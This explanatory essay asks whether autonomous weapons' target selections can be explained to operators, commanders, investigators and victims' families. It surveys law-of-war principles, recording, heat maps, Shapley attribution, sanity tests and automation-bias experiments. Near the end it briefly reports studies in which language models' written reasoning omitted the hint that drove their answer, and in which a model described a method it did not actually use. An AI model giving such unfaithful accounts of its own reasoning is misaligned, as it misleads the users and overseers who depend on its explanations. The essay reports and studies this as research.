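# Can autonomous weapons' targeting decisions be explained to their users and to the people they harm?

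## What would count as an explanation, and for whom?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed against airborne threats, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Armed forces have mostly used weapons like it against plainly military targets, such as incoming missiles, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) expects that to change, because machine learning lets a weapon recognise more kinds of target in more kinds of place.

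When an autonomous weapon kills someone, people will ask why. They may want to know what happened inside the machine, or who allowed it and on what grounds. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may not answer the questions of the dead person's family.

### What the weapon is

On 4 September 2026, after years of negotiation, a UN group of governmental experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a description of these weapons. Sari's blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it from paragraph 25 of the group's report. It describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description is not yet binding, and the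 convention's review conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a new instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Sari thinks the words "operating together" leave much undefined. In a military network, one sensor may pick up a possible target, a program elsewhere may check it, and a third device may fire. The devices that do each job can change with the circumstances. On that reading, the weapon has no fixed set of components, so anyone who wanted to explain a strike would first have to work out which machines took part in it.

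People give the weapon a target profile, which is the set of features or the category that it should treat as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives examples in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026): the shape of a type of military vehicle, its heat or radar signature, and its speed and direction. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits the profile, so whoever launches it cannot know beforehand exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence. The ICRC even counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, while Sari excludes them, arguing that a mine only reacts to whatever disturbs it and never compares one candidate with another.

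### From the plan to the strike

Militaries choose targets in many steps, most of which come long before any weapon is launched. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several armed forces' published doctrines into four phases: planners set the aims, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, a unit carries out the mission, and someone assesses the result. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it may originate in any of the first three.

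NATO's procedure, which Sari describes, shows how many human decisions can go into choosing a target. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the sets of targets that staff may work on. Intelligence staff then find and describe candidates and check how accurate and recent the information is. Candidates then go through a formal review of whether they are lawful targets. Commanders rank those that pass and approve some of them for attack. Just before firing, the unit has to make what soldiers call a positive identification, which means satisfying itself that it has found the approved target. If a target turns up too late for this process, staff apply the same tests faster and with less paperwork.

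An autonomous weapon carries out the last steps of that process. Sari's clearest example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area searching for targets. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are a lawful kind of target. They build a library of the signals those radars emit, set how close a match must be, and mark out the area, but they don't need to know where any radar is. After launch, the Harpy compares the signals it detects with the library and dives on a radar that matches. It aborts the attack if the radar switches off before impact.

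Sari's second example starts from the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets through its camera. An operator normally assigns each bomb its own target, but Sari imagines a freer use, in which commanders send such a weapon to hunt for two kinds of vehicle at once, say mobile air-defence launchers and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them are. The weapon would classify what it saw, rank the matches, divide the attack among them and follow each chosen vehicle until it struck. The Harpy recognises a radar by its emissions, the feature that makes it a radar. The imagined weapon would rely instead on visual features it had learned to associate with a launcher or a gun, so explaining afterwards why it struck a particular vehicle would raise the harder question of how well those features identify launchers and guns.

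"Decision" is a loose word for what the machine does in either case. The ICRC holds that a person always makes the decision to attack, by launching the weapon, and that the machine carries out technical tasks. That is a fair point about responsibility, but after launch no person picks out the particular radar or truck.

### Three ways of sharing the work

How much the people involved can explain depends heavily on their role in the strike. They may approve each target, watch the weapon with the ability to stop it, or set only a target profile, an area and a length of time before releasing the weapon.

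| Step | A person approves each target | A person supervises | A person sets profile, area and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what kinds of thing to attack | Person | Person | Person |
| Finding a candidate and matching it | Often machine | Machine | Machine |
| Going ahead against this candidate | Person | Machine, unless the person stops it | Machine |
| Calling the attack off | Person | Person, if there is time | Only a rule built in beforehand |

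A setting on the American Patriot air-defence missile system determines whether an operator decides to fire. In manual mode, as Blanchard and Bruun describe it, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire. In "auto-fire" mode, it fires without the operator. Both modes use the same launcher and software, so explaining a Patriot strike properly requires knowing which mode the system was in.

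Apart from mines, almost all autonomous weapons now in military use have a human supervisor who can intervene, according to the ICRC. Supervision works best in simple conditions. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes older defensive systems whose user is on site and whose target profile covers little more than projectiles in the sky. Such a user is more likely to understand what might trigger the weapon, and can notice when the surroundings change. The Harpy belongs in the last column, as would the hunting weapon that Sari imagines.

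In the first column the machine is a decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who then decides whether to attack. Israel's Habsora is one, according to press reports. It compares phone, image and location data and suggests targets to intelligence analysts. For Blanchard and Bruun, the main difference between these systems and autonomous weapons is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

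The analyst may accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Approval can then become a formality, and a decision-support system begins to work like an unsupervised weapon. Still, an explanation shown to an analyst can change what happens next, because the analyst can refuse. Evidence about decision-support systems applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because nobody can refuse once an unsupervised weapon has been launched.

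### Causes and justifications

According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft experts' report before governments in the summer of 2026 called for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. People who agree that weapons should be explainable may still want different things from an explanation.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a confusion between two meanings of "explanation". Machine learning researchers often use the word for a simplified model that imitates a complicated one, sometimes only for cases similar to the one being explained. The paper compares such models to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where the simplified model fails can learn a lot from it, but a lay person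 who doesn't know may be misled. Philosophers and psychologists use the word for an answer to a why-question, which usually involves a contrast, such as why this truck was targeted and not the one behind it. A good answer gives the few causes that matter to the person asking and lets them ask follow-up questions.

All of that concerns causal explanation, an account of what made the system produce this output rather than another. A justification is an account of why the attack was permissible, given by someone who can be held to it. For example, "someone stepped on the pressure plate" can be a complete causal explanation of a death by landmine, but it leaves out who laid the mine on that path and whether they had any right to.

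An attack can also have a causal explanation or a justification without having both. Engineers might trace every step by which a weapon matched a school bus to a profile for troop carriers, without making the attack any more defensible. A commander might also have excellent grounds for attacking a radar site, and the weapon might hit the right radar only because of a software fluke that no one can trace. That attack would be justified but have no causal explanation, so the commander would have reason to worry about whether the next launch would hit the right target.

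Justification in war has a settled vocabulary, much of it in three principles of the law of war.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. An object's status can change too. A civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so.

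The proportionality rule allows for harm to nearby civilians in a lawful attack. It forbids an attack if the harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The principle of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it as low as they can.

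Lawyers disagree about how an attacker can apply these rules to a target that nobody has yet picked. The ICRC wants commanders to judge every possible strike before they activate the weapon, so it wants tight limits on the possible strikes, the area and how long the weapon runs. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, so no one can fully meet it at launch, when that object is still unknown. If the ICRC is right, the commander can offer a single justification that covers whatever the weapon goes on to hit. On Sari's view, that justification is incomplete at launch, and either the machine's matching or a person brought back into the process has to complete it.

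### Before, during and after

An explanation given before launch can only be general. It can describe what the sensors measure, what the profile contains, how often the weapon went wrong in tests, and how darkness, bad weather or an enemy decoy might affect it. It cannot explain why the weapon chose a particular vehicle, because the weapon has not chosen one yet. But this is the only one of the three moments when an explanation can still prevent the launch.

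An explanation during an attack is useful only if someone can act on it, which requires a working communications link and enough time to understand the display. The supervisor of a gun that shoots at incoming missiles has seconds. Militaries want autonomous weapons for places where the enemy jams communications, as Blanchard and Bruun note, and when that happens, the supervisor may see nothing.

An explanation given after a strike can finally address that particular strike and the people it harmed. It comes too late to protect them, though it may help protect others. Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expected and the advantage the attacker anticipated at the time, so a commander who justifies a strike afterwards needs to have made that judgement before the launch. If nobody made it, a good result cannot make up for its absence. Even a terrible result does not prove that a judgement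 was careless.

### Who is asking

Mittelstadt and colleagues noticed that, in civilian uses of AI, the people who build a system want to know whether it works as intended, while the people subject to it want to know whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. In war, more groups of people have questions, and the stakes are much higher.

An operator must decide whether to trust the weapon in the conditions at hand, such as smoke or the presence of decoys. A full account of the software would be useless at that moment. The operator needs a short, truthful warning that conditions are now outside those in which the weapon performs well, while there is still time to act.

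A commander deciding whether a launch is permissible mostly needs to predict what the weapon will strike, which means knowing what else in the area might fit the target profile. In an example from the ICRC, a weapon set to look for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well be triggered by similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A commander who can foresee this has what the decision requires, even without knowing how the image recognition works.

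An investigator who later asks what went wrong needs records of the target profile, the software version, what the sensors detected, which mode the system was in, and who gave which order. The weapon may not have malfunctioned. If it found a truck that matched its profile, the fault lies with whoever thought the profile was safe to use on that road that week.

The family asks why their relative was killed and who decided it. The answer to the first question depends on whether the weapon took him for a target or he was standing beside one. If it took him for a target, it may be possible to explain what caused the match. If he was a bystander, the match explains very little about his death, and the family is asking why someone accepted the risk to bystanders or never considered it. The answer to the second question has to be a person. With a decision-support system, at least an analyst or officer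 approved this target, but the person who approved an autonomous weapon's launch did so perhaps hours earlier, without knowing that it would affect this man or this house.

Other civilians in the area want to know how to avoid being mistaken for a target. An army has reason to withhold that advice, since it would also teach its enemy how to hide.

The operator, the commander and the investigator mostly want causes and forecasts, which better testing and records might supply. The family also wants a cause, along with a justification from someone who can be held to it. When no person chose the target, which of these needs can anyone meet, and which would remain unmet even with a perfect record of what the machine did?

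## What can be reconstructed from a weapon that chose its own target?

To work out why an autonomous weapon struck a particular truck, investigators need a record of what the weapon sensed and computed, and a method for turning that record into an explanation people can follow. The record may be destroyed with the weapon, and the method may produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the software reached its output. Researchers have found it hard to tell merely plausible explanations from faithful ones, which report what actually drove the output.

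### What the weapon could record

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. The box would store timestamped records of sensor data, motor commands, the robot's internal state and its software's high-level decisions. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of engineering practices, also includes the operator's behaviour among the data to record. For weapons, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) calls for records of where the input data came from, which alternatives the system considered and which action it selected.

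If the weapon records only the score of the truck it attacked, and not the scores of the other possible targets, nobody can work out why it passed over the truck behind.

| Record | What it could settle | Where it would be after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What was in view, and how clearly | On the weapon, unless it sent the data out |
| Detections and scores, including rejected candidates | What the software took the truck for, and what it passed over | On the weapon, unless it sent them out |
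| Software version | Which software investigators should test | With the attacker and the manufacturer |
| Mission settings: target profile, score needed to attack, area, time limit | What people had told the weapon to look for | With the attacker, and perhaps in the wreckage |
| Operator inputs | Whether anyone approved, watched or tried to stop the attack | With the attacker |

An inquiry can reach wrong conclusions if investigators don't know which software version the weapon was running. If the manufacturer updates the recognition software a week after the strike, investigators who test the current version are testing a different system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which deals with civilian software, recommends that every incident report give the exact model and system version, and that developers keep a log of what they changed in each version.

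Autonomous weapons could keep a digital record of every target they consider, reject or attack, but they don't do so automatically. A computer that scores many camera frames a second discards each score after using it, unless an engineer has written software to save the scores and found somewhere to store them. Emerging Europe's *From battlefield to courtroom* therefore overstates the case when it says that autonomous weapons leave such a record.

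The attacker also holds most of these records and may have reason to alter them. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) proposed tamper-proof records of every engagement, which a treaty organisation could ask to see. The records were meant to prove that a human had directly controlled the attack, which is a narrower aim than explaining it. The same safeguards would be just as useful for records of an attack that no human had directly controlled.

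### How the record gets lost

A munition like the Harpy destroys itself on its target. A recorder built to survive that, as flight recorders are built to survive crashes, would add weight and cost to a weapon meant to fly only once.

Recorders also run out of space and overwrite their oldest data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, a flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, but a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A recording that short might cover a weapon's final dive but miss the moment, several minutes earlier, when the weapon first classified the target vehicle and began to follow it.

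A weapon could transmit its data before impact, but often not in the jammed areas where militaries want autonomy. If jamming blocks the transmission and the weapon explodes, investigators may have little more than what its users knew at launch. The weapons that depend least on people after launch may therefore be the hardest to investigate.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence that any AI system leaves by how fast it disappears. The numbers inside the processor as it computes disappear first, often within a single request. Logs last longer, if logging was on. The trained model and its training data last longest, but they usually stay with the developer, so the people first affected by a failure tend to have the least access to the evidence that could best explain it.

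In war, that imbalance is between the two sides. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian experts who examined the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 could read its terrain images and the code listing its target types because the files were unencrypted. Such files reveal what a drone was looking for, but not what it matched in its last seconds. Hardware alone reveals even less. When Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&amp;Sanctions* (2026) announced that a similar small computer had been found in a Russian cruise missile, the agency said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI.

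Investigators on the attacker's side can do much more. With the recorded sensor data and a copy of the software, they can replay the moment of selection and vary the input to see what changes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a replay may give a different result if the model version, settings, data processing or random seed doesn't match the original. They call for a verifiable, time-stamped link between a system's behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it. An image classifier with fixed weights should produce repeatable results more reliably than a chatbot does, but investigators still need the raw frames it processed on board, because a compressed video saved at a ground station is a different input.

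Even a good replay of the image classifier may miss the cause of an error. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) point out in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that an error in one part of a weapon can cause errors in others, often in ways that are difficult to trace. For example, a navigation fault might place a weapon 500 metres from where its software calculated it to be. The classifier would then correctly recognise a truck that was outside the permitted area.

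The output of a replay is also hard to interpret. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), by the law professor Scott Sullivan, gives three reasons why military AI is opaque: armies keep it secret, most people lack the technical knowledge, and neural networks work in a way that doesn't match human thinking. Sullivan calls tracing a network's prediction back to the data "functionally impossible", although a computer given the model and the input can list every calculation that led to the score. But the list may run to millions of steps, and nobody can read it as a reason for attacking a truck. Explanation methods try to summarize it, but they have to leave almost everything out.

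### Turning the record into an explanation

Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish transparency, which means seeing how a model works inside, from post-hoc interpretation, which means explaining a particular output after the model has produced it. Investigators will mostly rely on post-hoc methods, because the weapon's makers chose the model long before the strike.

Heat maps are the most familiar of these for images. Suppose software gives a picture of a truck a score of 0.90 for "rocket launcher". The simplest heat map measures, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. This is the gradient, ∂f/∂x, where x is the image and f(x) is the score. Software colours the pixels with the largest values, and an analyst might see a bright patch over the truck's bed.

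That measurement has a weakness. Once the software is nearly certain, small changes to any pixel may barely affect the score, including changes to the pixels that mattered most. Integrated Gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline image x′, such as a black rectangle, and fading in the real picture. It adds up the gradients along the way:

(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα

Here α runs from 0, the baseline, to 1, the real picture. Another method, Grad-CAM, measures how strongly each patch of the image affects the score, using a late layer of the network in which each cell summarises a patch. Many newer image networks are transformers, which divide the picture into patches and calculate how much weight each patch should give to the others. Researchers can turn those weights, called attention, into a heat map too.

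All heat maps show which part of an image mattered, but not what about it mattered. A bright patch over the truck's bed might come from launch tubes, irrigation pipes or a shadow. The maps can also be coarse. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of one map covered a square of 16 by 16 pixels, too large to show the boundaries between fingers. A distant vehicle might occupy only a few such squares.

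Feature attribution gives numbers to named features instead of pixels. Some versions rely on a simplified local model with one fixed weight per feature. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example to explain why a single weight can mislead. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee won't change their mind if they learn it has three wings, since it may have lost one. If they learn it has two, they may decide it is a fly. They would think it was a spider only if they learned that it had eight legs and no wings. How much the wings matter depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs.

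A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output, such as "the weapon would not have attacked if the engine had been cold." Investigators find one by altering the input and rerunning the software until the decision changes, usually looking for the smallest change that works. They can do this without understanding how the model works internally, as long as they can run it. Photographs are harder to alter, because removing the pipes from a picture of a truck requires painting in what would have been behind them.

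Investigators can also search the training data for the examples that the model treats as most similar to the target. If the closest matches to a farm truck are launchers photographed on farm tracks, that is a clue about what the software had learned.

Designers can avoid some of this trouble by building a model that people can read from the start. The Harpy comes close, since its users can inspect its library of radar signals and compare it with the signal the weapon detected. Maathuis, in *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations*, mentions an earlier decision-support model for cyber operations that estimated an attack's effects using fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules with degrees of truth. Readable models are harder to build for cameras, because nobody knows how to write rules that reliably identify a launcher from its pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*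 (2025) describes a possible middle way, an image network designed so that people can interpret it patch by patch. Sullivan cautions that opaque models may not outperform readable ones, though many engineers believe they do.

The last family consists of written rationales from language models, which would suit a decision-support system better than a munition. Maathuis quotes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig as saying that "explanations are not decisions, they are stories about decisions", which describes such rationales well. A language model generates text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of what came before. When an analyst asks why the system ranked a house first, the model composes an answer this way from the question, the data it has been given and its training. This procedure does not ensure that the answer matches the calculation that produced the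 ranking.

### One truck, three true explanations

A small made-up case can show how explanations compete even when investigators know everything about the software. Take a weapon that scores objects on shape (S), heat (H) and location (L), and attacks anything that scores 0.80 or more. It has attacked a truck that had the shape, heat and location of a launcher. The investigators rerun the software with every combination of those features:

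| Features present | None | S | H | L | S, H | S, L | H, L | S, H, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The truck scored 0.90, which is 0.80 more than an object with none of the features. (The threshold is also 0.80, but this is a coincidence.) How much of that rise came from shape depends on the order in which the features are added. Shape adds 0.30 if it comes first, taking the score from 0.10 to 0.40. It adds 0.50 if heat and location are already present, taking the score from 0.40 to 0.90. Neither figure is more correct than the other.

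The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this kind in the 1950s, when he was looking for a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. His answer was to let the members join in every possible order and average what each one adds on joining. In symbols, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where n is the number of features and v(T) is the score when only the features in the group T are present. The sum runs over every group T that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to that group, and the first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With three features there are six orders:

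| Order of joining | S adds | H adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, L | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| S, L, H | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| H, S, L | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| H, L, S | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| L, S, H | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L, H, S | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The formula gives the same figures by grouping identical cases. For shape, the calculation is ⅓ × 0.30 + ⅙ × 0.40 + ⅙ × 0.40 + ⅓ × 0.50 = 0.40. The three shares add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

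Without shape the truck would have scored 0.40, without location 0.60, and without heat 0.70. All three scores are below the 0.80 threshold, so removing any one feature would have stopped the attack. The attack therefore depended on heat as much as on shape, even though heat has the smallest share and an investigator might report it as a minor cause and shape as the main one.

The question of what would have saved the people in the truck therefore has three true answers, and whoever writes the report has to choose which to give. "Had it not looked like a launcher" points to the engineers who trained the software on shapes. "Had it not been parked there" can seem to blame the driver, although it might equally point to the officer who marked that place as suspicious. "Had the engine been cold" makes the deaths sound like bad luck. Even if the report lists all three, the one that comes first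 or makes the headline will affect whom people blame.

The threshold also affects these answers. At a threshold of 0.65, the weapon would have attacked the truck even if its engine had been cold, so the counterfactual about heat would be false, although the Shapley shares would not change. At 0.95, the weapon would not have attacked the truck. This is a fourth true counterfactual, and it concerns a person's choice of threshold rather than the truck.

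Investigators must decide what to substitute for an "absent" location, because every truck is somewhere. They might use an ordinary road or the average of all the places in the training data. Each substitute could produce different scores, and therefore different shares and counterfactuals. Investigators face the same problem with real image software, where the inputs are thousands of pixels.

### Checking an explanation against the machine

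Anyone can recompute eight scores, but researchers have to test explanation methods for a large image network indirectly. The best-known test begins by deliberately damaging the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made heat maps for trained networks and then replaced the networks' learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not, however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and learns nothing. If such a method were used to explain a strike, it could outline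 the truck whether or not the software had learned anything about trucks.

In the picture produced by Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the team had scrambled several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. An analyst looking only at the picture could easily have taken it for a sound explanation.

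In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks had learned no real connection between the pictures and the labels, yet some methods still produced maps that looked sensible.

The closest civilian counterpart to a weapon's target recognition is the object detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and names it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the scrambling test to several detectors. At least one failed when the study used a variant of Guided Backpropagation to explain where a box's edges lay.

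Newer work shows that methods can pass this test. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, the maps of a trained network were centred closely on the hand, and they became a nearly uniform blur after the researchers scrambled the network's last stages. The maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* also changed greatly.

But whether a method passes can depend on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image network with a built-in heat map. After scrambling, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, where 1 means the same pattern, so by that measure the map had barely changed and the method failed. The researchers then compared the most important tenth of the patches in each map. Only 10.9% matched, close to the roughly 10% expected by chance, so the method passed on this measure. Smooth maps tend to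 have high cosine similarity whatever they are based on. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out another common measure for a related reason, because traces of the input image can survive the scrambling and keep the similarity deceptively high.

Passing the scrambling test is also weak evidence that a method is useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the test as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can respond to the network's weights and still be no use for the task.

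Deletion tests are more demanding. Researchers remove the parts of an image that a heat map marks as most important, then the next most important, and track the network's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied this test to a network that sorts breast scans into malignant, benign and clear. It summarised each run by the area under the confidence curve, so a lower figure is better.

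When the researchers removed patches by painting them black, a random order scored 0.355 and all the methods in that comparison scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the heat maps looked hardly better than chance. The researchers suspect that the black patches confused the network, which had never seen anything like them. They then blocked the chosen patches inside the network. The random order now scored 0.512, and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336. The same maps looked nearly worthless or clearly informative depending on how the researchers removed the patches.

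Those two methods also produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion, despite their equal scores. *qZACH-ViT* reports a similar disagreement over a single medical image: some methods highlighted a narrow area near the bottom, while others highlighted a wide area. At an inquiry after a strike, two experts could each use a respectable method and point to different parts of the truck. The breast-scan network was right only 57% of the time, so its exact rankings may not hold for better models. The disagreement matters more than the rankings, because a deletion test can't settle it when both methods score the same.

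Written rationales need a different test, since there is no map to compare. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They then read the models' written reasoning in the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A decision-support system with the same flaw might rank a house highly as a target because of one phone signal but produce a rationale that mentions only vehicle movements.

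Researchers can sometimes check a rationale by looking inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both studies used models that have since been overtaken, so the percentages are out of date, but an army could run the same tests on whatever model it planned to use.

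None of these experiments involved military targets. A weapon's camera may have to deal with smoke, camouflage and an enemy trying to fool it. Poolpol and colleagues point to earlier research in which changes too small for a person to notice altered the heat map. An army that wants to rely on heat maps after a strike would need to run these tests beforehand, on its own software and in the conditions where it plans to fight.

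### Who accepted the risk

Suppose the recorder survived, the replay matched, and every method traced the software's score of 0.90 for a farmer's truck to the truck's shape, its warm engine and the track where it was parked. The investigators would have a complete causal explanation of the score, but they still wouldn't know why a score of 0.80 was enough for an attack.

Someone chose the 0.80 threshold. Suppose tests before the launch had found that 2% of farm trucks scored above 0.80 and almost none above 0.95, but that the higher setting would have let a third of the real launchers escape. Whoever chose 0.80 accepted a risk to farmers to destroy more launchers. They may have had good reasons, or they may have kept the factory setting without looking at the tests. The weapon's behavior and records would have been the same in either case.

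Some researchers hope to infer a system's purpose from its behaviour. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a way to analyse a recorded run of an autonomous system that has done harm. The method generates variations on what happened and measures how far the system acted as if it intended the outcome. This could help distinguish a weapon that steered towards a truck from one that drifted into it. But the method measures only the machine's behaviour, and a weapon that aimed at the truck may have been doing what its users had asked.

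Records of human choices would come closer to an explanation. Conn and colleagues want developers to keep a database for each military system, listing its autonomous functions, their known risks and the people responsible at every stage from design to deployment. Their worked example is a system that targets people by face or posture, whose testers must ask whether it can recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering. From such a database, investigators could learn who was supposed to ask about farm trucks and whether anyone did. To learn why that person thought the risk was acceptable, they would need to ask them or find notes made before the launch.

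## Do explanations help the people who use these weapons?

An analyst who uses a decision-support system may have minutes to accept or reject a recommended target, while investigators can spend months studying a heat map. An explanation helps that analyst if it leads them to accept more of the system's correct recommendations and reject more of its wrong ones.

Explanations need to do more than raise the analyst's trust. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who look for brief awakenings in sleep recordings gave an average trust score of 8.8 to an AI that explained its answers, 7.3 to an AI that didn't, and 8.4 to their own manual scoring. The researchers took these scores as a strong sign of misplaced trust.

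Even a rise in accuracy can hide a problem. Suppose a system recommends 100 vehicles as rocket launchers and 90 of them really are launchers. The figures below are made up:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers approved for attack (of 90) | 63 | 72 |
| Other vehicles approved for attack (of 10) | 3 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 77 |

The analysts make more correct decisions with explanations, but they also approve attacks on five wrong vehicles instead of three. If only 50 of the 100 vehicles were launchers and the analysts accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, explanations would reduce their correct decisions from 70 to 65 and increase the wrong attacks they approve from 15 to 25. So an army needs to know both how people respond to right advice and how they respond to wrong advice.

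People have died both when users relied too much on automation and when they rejected correct output from it. In 2003, Patriot missile systems were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to take it.

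### How readily people change their answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. Each participant saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. Participants didn't know that a robot then agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. After hearing from the robot, they could change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

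The 135 participants in the laboratory changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, participants changed their answer after 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers 65.1% of the time even when a plain machine disagreed with them through a text box.

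The participants who changed their answers may not have been careless. In the laboratory, they were less confident at the start than those who kept their answers, averaging about 49 versus 66 on a 100-point scale. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were, and if it was, changing their answers would often have made sense. The robot said at the start that it could be wrong, but participants never learned how often, or which answers had been correct. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make the stakes feel grave, and they say it doesn't model real military targeting.

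Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wing tips. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden planes. In most rounds they received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher rate at which Holbrook's participants changed their answer after a disagreement.

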